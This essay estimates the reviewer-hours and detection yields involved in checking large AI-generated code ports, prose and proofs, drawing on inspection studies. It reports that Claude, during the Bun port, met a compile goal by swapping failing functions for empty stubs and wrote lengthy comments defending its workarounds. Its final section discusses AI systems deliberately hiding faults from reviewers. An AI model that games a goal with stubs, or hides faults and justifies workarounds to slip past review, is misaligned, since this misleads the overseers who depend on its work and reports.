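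Teams of four reviewers did no better than teams of two, even though reviewers on the same team rarely found the same defects. With so little overlap, four reviewers should have found twice as many defects as two. Porter and colleagues noticed that teams of four rejected a larger share of their members' reports at the meeting, and suspected that some of the rejected reports were real defects.

### False alarms and early results

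Reviewers also report things that aren't defects, and someone has to spend time dismissing them. In an interim report from 1994, after 17 inspections, Porter and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of the issues reviewers wrote down while preparing were true defects. By the end of the experiment, the figure was 13 per cent. About half of the reported issues were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance.

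In the interim data, 31 per cent of the defects reviewers had written down were rejected at meetings, compared with 26 per cent in the final data. About a third of the true defects in the interim data, and 30 per cent in the final data, were first raised at a meeting.

Other interim results did not last. Two teams of two had looked like the most effective arrangement, but that was based on six inspections, and the advantage had disappeared by the end. The median elapsed time rose from ten working days in the interim report (eight before the meeting and two for repairs) to 21 in the final one. A company that changed its procedure after the first 17 inspections would have paid for a second team and probably gained nothing.

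### Reading code compared with running it

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared reading code with two kinds of testing, in which programmers look for faults by running the program. In the study, 32 professionals and 42 advanced students checked small programs containing 34 faults in all. The programmers who wrote them had made at least 19 of the faults by accident, and the researchers planted some of the others.

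The code readers worked out what each part of a program did, combined these descriptions into one for the whole program and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, people wrote test cases from the specification and ran them. In structural testing, they studied the code and ran tests until they had executed every statement.

Professionals found more faults by reading than by functional or structural testing, and found them faster. Students found faults at about the same rate with all three techniques. One group of students found as many faults by reading as by functional testing, and fewer by structural testing. The other group found equally many with each technique.

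Reading may have worked better for the professionals because they had more experience, an average of ten years as programmers compared with less than two for the students. But the groups also used different programming languages and different selections of programs. The programs contained no comments, so reading might work even better on well-documented programs.

The only figures for hourly rates are second-hand. IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast* gives 3.3 defects an hour for code inspection at a NASA software laboratory and 1.8 for testing, and credits a 1987 article by other researchers. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* puts the advantage at about 80 per cent and lists Basili and Selby as one of two sources. Since 3.3 is 83 per cent more than 1.8, both pages may describe the same experiment, so counting them as two confirmations would be unwise.

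Readers found more faults in the connections between parts of a program, while functional testers found more faults in the order of its steps. Readers were also the best at estimating what share of the faults they had found, which helps in deciding whether a program needs another check.

### Two ways of reading at Bosch

The Bosch experiments measured reading time and the number of defects found on the same code. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, studied 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in three rounds of 20. Each developer reviewed two modules of telecommunications software alone and without a time limit. The modules had 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 known defects. An experienced developer, usually the module's author, had planted defects of the kind that testing usually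 finds.

For one module, the developers used a checklist of 27 questions, such as whether the program gives every variable a value before using it. For the other, they used perspective-based reading, in which each person takes on a role. A "code analyst" mapped which functions call which, wrote down what each does and compared this with the specification. A "tester" invented test cases and worked through them mentally.

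The researchers then paired the readers and counted the defects that at least one reader in each pair had found. Pairs found an average of 58 to 78 per cent of the defects, depending on the round and the technique. The last column of the table is the average length of the two modules divided by the average reading time.

| Round | Average module | Minutes per reader, checklist | Minutes per reader, perspective | Lines an hour |
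|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 501 lines | 115 | 146 | 231 |
| Second | 791 lines | 119 | 133 | 377 |
| Third | 501 lines | 168 | 151 | 189 |

At these speeds, two readers spend 5 to 11 reviewer-hours per 1,000 lines, not counting the meeting. Pairs found one defect for every 28 to 60.5 minutes of combined reading time, or about one or two per reviewer-hour.

Pairs who used perspective-based reading found more defects in every round, and the published effect sizes imply a gain of about 9 to 15 percentage points. These pairs also needed less time per defect, although each person spent longer reading in the first two rounds. Changing how people read raised the yield here, whereas increasing the number of reviewers from two to four at Lucent had no visible effect.

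The developers' schedules determined their groups, so assignment wasn't random. But each developer used both techniques, and the groups used them in opposite orders, so a difference in reading skill between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. A larger concern is that the developers were all taking a course on finding defects, and the modules they reviewed contained 14 to 29 defects per 1,000 lines. Reviewers on an ordinary working day, with no reason to expect so many defects, might find a smaller share of them.

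### Planted errors in medical papers

Reviewers for medical journals find a much smaller share of planted errors than the Bosch developers did. For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

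*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial that randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training. The reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent. Training had only a small effect.

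These yields probably understate what the reviewers noticed. A journal asks for a recommendation, not a complete list of errors, so a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for a third. But early stopping can't explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40 per cent of them reported that patients had been assigned to treatments in a biased way, which was enough to undermine the trial's whole result.

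### Mathematicians judging short proofs

Experiments on proofs have been small, and they measure agreement among reviewers better than how many errors they find. In *How mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians read short arguments and decide whether they were valid. Besides checking the logic line by line, the mathematicians used informal reasoning and sometimes tested a doubtful step on examples, as referees do.

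In *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) compared the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out why one line followed from the last. This is one reason why checking a proof takes longer than reading it. The mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even a short argument was valid.

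In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians one argument from undergraduate calculus and again got conflicting verdicts. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

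The people who accepted the argument seem to have had a different standard for how much a proof must spell out, much as lawyers differ on what counts as relevant. If they had simply overlooked a flaw, most of them should have changed their verdict when they saw it. More reading time wouldn't settle such a disagreement, and because the right verdict is itself in dispute, one can't calculate what share of readers reached it. Referees of research papers may disagree less, since they can ask the author to fill in a step, or more, since there are many more steps to dispute.

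### What another reader adds

Suppose one reader catches an error with probability y, and so misses it with probability 1 − y. Two readers who work independently both miss it with probability (1 − y)², and n readers all miss it with probability (1 − y)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them catches it is therefore

1 − (1 − y)ⁿ.

With a yield of 30 per cent, about that of the medical reviewers, two readers would catch 51 per cent of the errors and three would catch 66 per cent. A journal would need nine readers to catch 95 per cent. If the Bosch readers were independent, the same formula converts a pair's yield of 58 to 78 per cent into a yield of 35 to 53 per cent for one person.

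The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reader catches 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, one reader still finds 50 per cent overall, but further readers mostly find the same easy errors again.

| Readers | Yield if all errors are equally easy | Yield if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
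| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

Two equally able readers have a combined yield of 1 − (1 − y)² − σ², where the loss, σ², is the variance of the detection probability from one error to another. The probabilities in the example lie 0.4 above and below the average, so σ² is 0.16 and the yield falls from 75 to 59 per cent.

The Bosch data suggest that a few defects were hard for everyone to find, though only three were missed. About ten developers read each of six modules with the perspective-based technique. Together they missed 3 of the 65 known defects, one in each of three modules. Ten readers make five pairs. If each pair independently found 58 per cent of the defects, the lowest average yield for a pair, all five would miss a given defect only 1.3 per cent of the time (0.42⁵). At that rate, they would be expected to miss less than one of the 65.

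Readers can also find more defects than the formula predicts if they are good at finding different ones. Laitenberger and colleagues give an example in which two readers each specialise in a different half of the defects, catching 80 per cent of that half and 12 per cent of the other. Each reader finds 46 per cent of all defects on average, so the formula predicts that together they will find 71 per cent. But every defect is within one reader's specialty and outside the other's, so they actually find 1 − 0.2 × 0.88, or 82 per cent.

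Specialising can also reduce the number of defects found. If the two readers each catch only 60 per cent of the defects in their own half and 10 per cent in the other, together they find 64 per cent. Two general readers who each catch half of all the defects would find 75 per cent.

Laitenberger and colleagues showed that how seldom two reviewers report the same defect is a poor measure of how well they perform as a pair. Two careless readers who each catch 10 per cent of the defects at random will both catch only about one in 19 of the defects they find between them. The rarity of shared findings at Lucent could therefore mean that reviewers had different strengths, or that each of them missed most of the defects.

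### Longer sessions and tired readers

*A Family of Empirical Studies* describes an experiment in which 21 graduate students and 27 professionals inspected documents specifying what a program should do. Some read alone and then met to look for defects, some looked for defects alone and then met to combine their lists, and some searched alone twice. Those who searched twice found the most defects but also raised the most false alarms. Only 5 of the 42 defects were found more often in inspections with meetings, and for four of those the difference could have been due to chance.

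So these reviewers had not found everything they could in one round of reading, and a second round was more useful than an hour of discussion. They were reading requirements documents, which may contain more defects per page than code, and they did the second search as a separate round rather than extending the first.

Evidence on when a single session becomes too long is weaker. Black, van Rooyen and colleagues (1998), in *What makes a good reviewer and a good review for a general medical journal?*, found that review quality rose with the time reviewers spent, but only up to three hours. The reviewers chose how long to spend, so this finding has the same weakness as the industry records on speed. Lucent's developers generally kept to no more than 300 lines in at most two hours, but the experiment did not test this house rule.

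Psychologists have measured fatigue on simpler tasks. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Reading code is more varied and absorbing than watching a clock, so reviewers may last longer before their attention drops. None of these studies directly tested the common advice to stop after an hour or so by randomly assigning people to long and short code reviews.

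### Errors in AI-written work

Reviewers have also searched for planted errors in text and code written by AI. In an experiment by Sarti and colleagues (2025), translators working without highlights fixed 44 per cent of the serious errors planted in machine-translated texts, a share between those of the medical reviewers and the Bosch pairs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), paid reviewers looked for bugs in code written by a language model, some of them planted by other people. An AI model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than the human reviewers did.

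Neither experiment shows whether a machine's errors are harder to spot than a person's. People planted the errors in the translations and many of those in the code, and neither experiment included a comparison with errors in similar human-written work. The studies also used different material, so comparing 44 per cent with the yields from Bosch or the medical journals doesn't answer the question either.

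Reviewers may find a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve, even if each error is as visible as before, because errors will be rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Reviewers may similarly become less likely to notice a faulty change after approving many sound ones. The planted-error studies would not detect this effect, because they put many errors into a few pages.

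Researchers could compare human and AI errors directly by giving people and AI systems the same programming tasks, keeping the faults that each makes by accident, and matching the programs for length and difficulty. Extensive testing after the review would show most of the faults reviewers missed. The researchers would also have to hide who wrote each program, because reviewers say they are stricter with code they know an AI wrote.

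## Estimating the hours to check a machine-made program, text or proof

Dividing the size of a work by a review rate gives a first estimate of how long one person needs to read it. The table lists the most useful rates and, where measured, the share of errors that reviewers found.

| Task | Unit | Rate per hour | Source | Known yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code alone | Lines | 200 | Kemerer and Paulk, developers' logs from a course | More than half of defects |
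| Reviewing code on screen | Lines | 500 at most | Smart Bear, vendor's study at Cisco | Unknown |
| Reading code with planted defects | Lines | 189 to 377 | Laitenberger and colleagues, experiment at Bosch | 58 to 78% for two readers |
| Four-person code inspection | Lines per reviewer-hour | 17 | Fagan, company planning figures | About two-thirds in one case, with design inspection |
| Responsiveness review | Documents | 50 to 60 | Trade planning norm | 59% in a separate experiment |
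| Copyediting | Manuscript pages | 4 to 7 | Einsohn and Schwartz, handbook | Unknown |
| Post-editing | Manuscript pages | 1.2 to 3.7 | Timed studies of older systems | 44% of serious planted errors, in a later experiment |
| Refereeing mathematics | Printed pages | 2 to 2.5 | Greiffenhagen, recalled hours for an assumed 20 pages | Unknown |
| Reading a very hard proof | Printed pages | 1 | Hales's hope for a year's reading | Unknown |
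| Checking Wiles's proof line by line | Manuscript pages as submitted | 0.2 | Katz's recollection, converted to hours | Unknown |

The rate and the yield come from the same readers in the rows from Kemerer and Paulk and from Bosch, but from different people in the rows for responsiveness review and post-editing. For copyediting and refereeing, one can estimate the hours but not the share of errors that reviewers would find in that time.

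### Low, middle and high values

The next table applies these rates to two real programs, a hypothetical million words of prose, and a proof as long as the original classification of finite simple groups. The figures are in reviewer-hours and exclude time spent learning the context and repairing faults. The last column uses the 1,767-hour working year from Aczel and colleagues.

| Work | Low | Middle | High | Middle value in working years |
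|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's port, 800,000 lines | 1,600 | 4,000 | 47,000 | 2.3 |
| Bun's port, 780,000 lines | 1,600 | 3,900 | 46,000 | 2.2 |
| A million words, copyedited | 570 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.6 |
| A proof of 15,000 pages | 7,500 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 8.5 |

For code, the low value assumes one person reading 500 lines an hour, or 2 hours per 1,000 lines. The middle value assumes one person reading 200 lines an hour, or 5 hours per 1,000. The high value assumes Fagan's four-person inspection, which takes about 59 reviewer-hours per 1,000 lines, excluding rework. The middle value suits a company that wants one careful reading, and the high value applies only if the company intends to hold the inspection meetings.

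### How GitHub checked its port

GitHub's port took 14.5 weeks, or 580 working hours per person at 40 hours a week. To read every line in that time, GitHub would have needed about three people working full-time at 500 lines an hour, seven at 200 lines an hour, or 81 using Fagan's procedure.

Toub, who led the port, can't have read all 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work took about three weeks of Toub's time, or 120 hours. Reading every line in that time would mean about 6,700 lines an hour, with no time left for directing the AI. Teammates also reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) states that no human read all 800,000 lines.

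The team ported one component per pull request. The average request was 6,250 lines, far more than the 200 to 400 that Smart Bear recommends, and would take one reader 31 hours at 200 lines an hour. Along with automated tests and human review, users helped the team find faults. Engineer's Codex reports that the team put each new component straight into the main program and shipped 135 releases during the port, so people were using the early parts while agents were still writing the later ones. When something broke, the team presumably checked the most recently replaced component first. Users could only help with faults they noticed and reported.

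### How Sumner checked the Bun port

The time needed to read the Bun port depends on which lines are counted. The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig. The change that Sumner merged on 14 May added 1,009,272 lines, and by 8 July the program had about 780,000 lines of Rust. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 2,700 hours to read the Zig, 3,900 to read the July Rust and 5,000 to read every line added in the merged change. Checking a translation properly means reading it beside the original, and reading both the Zig and the July Rust would take 6,600 hours.

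Sumner read "a lot of the code" this way, but reading 500 lines an hour for 12 hours a day would cover only 66,000 lines in 11 days, about 8 per cent of the Rust. The true share was probably smaller, since Sumner was also directing up to 64 instances of Claude at a time.

The old program's tests did much of the checking. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions, each of which compares a result with the expected one. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running. Two other instances of Claude had also reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the first instance's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

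After the merge, the code went through 11 rounds of AI security review. The team also began fuzzing the parts of Bun that read files, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 pull requests with fixes, and people reviewed all of these pull requests.

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. That is one for every 41,000 lines, which is very low, but the count is a minimum because most users had not yet switched. Bun (2026) announced the finished version 1.4 only on 20 August. But the coding tool Claude Code had been running on the new version since June, so the port had already had serious use.

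Both companies gain from these success stories, since GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner does describe several regressions in detail, which is some reason to trust the Bun report.

### The cost of reading compared with the cost of writing

GitHub spent about $120,000 on AI use for its port. Having reviewers read the code once, at 200 lines an hour, would cost more than that if they earned over $30 an hour. For Bun, where the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, the break-even wage is $42 an hour.

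Reading would also use up much of the time saved. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to port Bun by hand, or 5,300 hours in total. Reading the Rust once at 200 lines an hour would take about three-quarters as long, and Fagan's procedure nearly nine times as long. Sumner's figure is a guess, but even if the true number is twice as high, one reading would take more than a third as long as porting by hand.

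Both teams could avoid most of this reading because they were copying a program that already worked. Other teams have used the original more directly, by comparing the new program's output with it. Anthropic describes a port of a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript in which the final check made this comparison for every command. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) ported part of the Ladybird web browser to about 25,000 lines of Rust and required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions.

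Engineer's Codex points out that an existing program serves as a specification, though agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. A new program has no original to compare it with and no tests that predate the AI's work. Someone has to decide what it should do, then either write tests for that or read the AI's tests. GitHub's and Bun's experience is therefore a poor guide to how much reading a new program of the same size would need.

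### A million words of prose

A million words is 4,000 manuscript pages, or about 13 books of 75,000 words. Einsohn and Schwartz give a range of 4 to 7 pages an hour for copyediting standard text, so a million words would take about 570 to 1,000 hours. The high value of 2,000 hours uses their slowest pace for difficult text, 2 pages an hour. A freelancer who bills 25 hours a week would need 23 weeks at 7 pages an hour and 80 weeks at 2. Just reading the text at Brysbaert's average speed would take about 70 hours.

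At an illustrative five minutes per claim, factual checking would add about 670 hours to the copyediting at two claims a page and about 2,700 at eight. Current AI systems seldom make spelling or grammar mistakes, so the low value for copyediting may well be enough for their prose. Factual checking would then take most of the hours, and there is no reliable rate for it.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

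One reader checking a 15,000-page proof at an hour a page would need 15,000 hours, or about eight and a half working years. The low estimate is based on half an hour a page, roughly the average for ordinary refereeing. The high estimate is based on five hours a page, Katz's pace on Wiles's proof, and comes to 42 working years.

Ten people could share the reading and finish in under a year at the middle rate, if they already knew the field. Each would have to rely on results from parts that others had read. If a computer checks the proof, people only have to read the definitions and the final statement, which would take an estimated 28 to 140 hours for the classification.

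### Assumptions behind the estimates

All of these figures use size as a measure of difficulty. In Fagan's records, an ordinary business program needed less than a quarter of the reviewer time per 1,000 lines that systems code did, and Katz spent ten times as long per page as an ordinary referee. An estimate based on size alone can therefore be several times too high or too low. Bun handles memory and network connections directly, as systems code does, which suggests that the middle value is too low. But long stretches of a mechanical port are probably easy to compare with the original, which would make the middle value too high. Only the first reason applies to a new program in a difficult area, because there is no original to compare it with.

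The rates also come from reviews in which the author was available to answer questions. The coder sat in Fagan's meetings, and Wiles answered Katz's questions almost daily. An AI system can answer at once, but its answer is more machine-written text to check, and it may be a guess at why an earlier session wrote the code that way. In the Bun port, written guidance partly made up for this. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide that reviewers could check the code against. Without such a record, estimates based on these rates are probably too low. The 20 per cent longer merge times that He and colleagues found for AI-written changes are weak evidence of how much too low, because merge times include waiting.

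Kemerer and Paulk's developers already knew the code they reviewed. Bun's developers had a similar advantage because the port kept the old design, and Sumner writes that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust. Outsiders would take longer. If 25 people shared GitHub's 800,000 lines and read 200 lines an hour, each would read for 160 hours, for a total of 4,000. If each first studied the program for a week, the total would rise by 1,000 hours. A week may be far too little for a large new program that nobody on the staff understands, so assuming that reviewers already know the code also makes the estimates too low.

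Attention limits how many hours a person can read in a day, and IBM's manual put the limit for inspection preparation at about four. At that pace, 4,000 hours of reading takes one person 1,000 working days, or about four and a half years instead of the 2.3 in the table. The reviewer-hours stay the same. If a company makes people read all day to finish sooner, they will probably miss more, though no experiment on code has measured how much.

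### Whether machines make the same kinds of error

The last assumption affects the yield more than the hours. Most readers in the inspection records were looking for mistakes made by people. If a machine's mistakes are harder to see, the same 4,000 hours will find fewer of them, and a company that wants a particular yield will have to pay for more readings.

Sumner shows the code behind some of the Bun regressions. Most came from passages that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. One involved `assert`, which checks that something is true while the program runs. Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`, but Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from the version that users receive, along with any code inside it. The port had a necessary step inside a `debug_assert!`, so a feature for web developers worked in the version used for testing but broke in the released one. Someone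 comparing the two programs side by side would probably have missed the error, because the two lines are nearly identical.

Another regression lowered the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The original set aside space for filenames in blocks of up to 2,048 entries, but the port used blocks of 64, marked in a comment as a placeholder to be replaced in a later phase. Two AI reviewers and the whole test suite missed the regression, but a person reading 200 lines an hour would have had a good chance of noticing the comment.

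These two cases don't show that a machine's errors are generally harder to find. Regressions are the errors left after the tests and the AI reviewers removed the others, so they are bound to look difficult. A human programmer new to Rust could also have made the `assert` mistake.

Some of Claude's behaviour during the port seems less typical of a professional programmer. When told to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds, which might reassure a reader who doesn't know about this habit. In response, Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

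Even if machine errors are no harder to see than human ones, one reading misses many of them. If each reader catches 50 per cent of the errors, it takes five independent readers to catch at least 95 per cent. Five readings of GitHub's port at 200 lines an hour would take 20,000 hours. The true number of hours would be higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

### Reading a random sample

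A company that can't afford 4,000 hours could draw pieces at random and read only those. Let p be the share of pieces that contain a fault, and y the chance that a reader notices the fault in a faulty piece. Each randomly drawn piece then has a probability of py of producing a finding, and the chance that n pieces produce none is

(1 − py)ⁿ.

The chance of finding nothing in n pieces falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/(ny), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a reader finds nothing, 3/(ny) is a 95 per cent upper bound on the share of faulty pieces. If the true share were higher, the reader would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing.

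If a reader who catches every error finds none in n pieces, the upper bound on the share of faulty pieces is 3/n, so 300 clean pieces give a bound of 1 per cent. A reader who catches half the errors needs 600 clean pieces for the same bound. At 50 lines each, those 600 pieces contain 30,000 lines, which take 150 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Spending another 15 minutes per piece to understand the surrounding code would double the total to 300 hours, less than a tenth of the time for GitHub's whole port.

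The sample has to come from the whole program. Reading 600 pieces from the same ten files is quicker, because the reader learns the context only ten times, but faults may cluster in other files. The yield is also an assumption. If readers notice only a quarter of faults, 600 clean pieces give a bound of 2 per cent. A company could measure the yield by planting faults in some of the pieces.

A sample with no faults is realistic only for code that has already been thoroughly tested. Lucent's inspections found a median of 12 defects per 1,000 lines, and at that rate a sample of 30,000 lines would contain about 360. If readers find faults in 30 of the 600 pieces, the estimated share of faulty pieces is 5 per cent divided by the yield of 0.5, or 10 per cent. A program of 800,000 lines has 16,000 such pieces, so about 1,600 would be faulty, but the sample wouldn't show which ones.

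That can still be worth knowing if the program is easy to regenerate. Anthropic advises teams to fix the process that produced the code rather than the code itself. A team could correct its instructions to the AI, generate the program again and draw a new sample. Each round would take 300 hours.

The natural unit for prose is the claim. Checking 600 claims at five minutes each takes 50 hours. If the checker recognises nine in ten false claims, checking 333 claims is enough for the 1 per cent bound and takes about 28 hours.

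### Faults that a sample misses

A bound of 1 per cent allows 160 faulty pieces among GitHub's 16,000, and a text with 8,000 claims could contain 80 false ones. A company might accept that in an internal tool or a travel guide, but a proof fails if it has one gap that nobody can fill. Suppose such a gap is on one page out of 15,000, and a referee reads 600 pages chosen at random. The sample has a 4 per cent chance of including that page, so with a yield of 50 per cent the referee has a 2 per cent chance of finding the gap.

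Random sampling also gives every fault equal weight, whether it is a misspelt message or a security hole. Reviewers can avoid this by reading the dangerous parts in full and sampling the rest. Rust makes some of these parts easy to find, because programmers have to label code as `unsafe` if the compiler can't check how it uses memory. By Sumner's count, Bun had about 27,000 lines inside `unsafe` blocks in July. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 135 hours, and longer in practice, because most blocks are a single line that makes sense only with the code around it. This approach depends on knowing in advance where the danger lies, and no label marks mistakes such as showing a customer's data to the wrong person.

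Deliberately hidden faults are the worst case. A person or AI system hiding a fault will try to make it look ordinary, so a yield measured on accidental errors no longer applies. If readers notice a hidden fault only 1 per cent of the time, 600 clean pieces give an upper bound of 50 per cent on the share of faulty pieces, which is no reassurance. The fault may also be spread over several pieces that are each harmless alone, so that no single piece is faulty. Drawing the sample after the work is finished at least prevents anyone from placing the fault where nobody will look. Reading every line would help only a little, because a reader who reached the fault would still have a 99 per cent chance of missing it.
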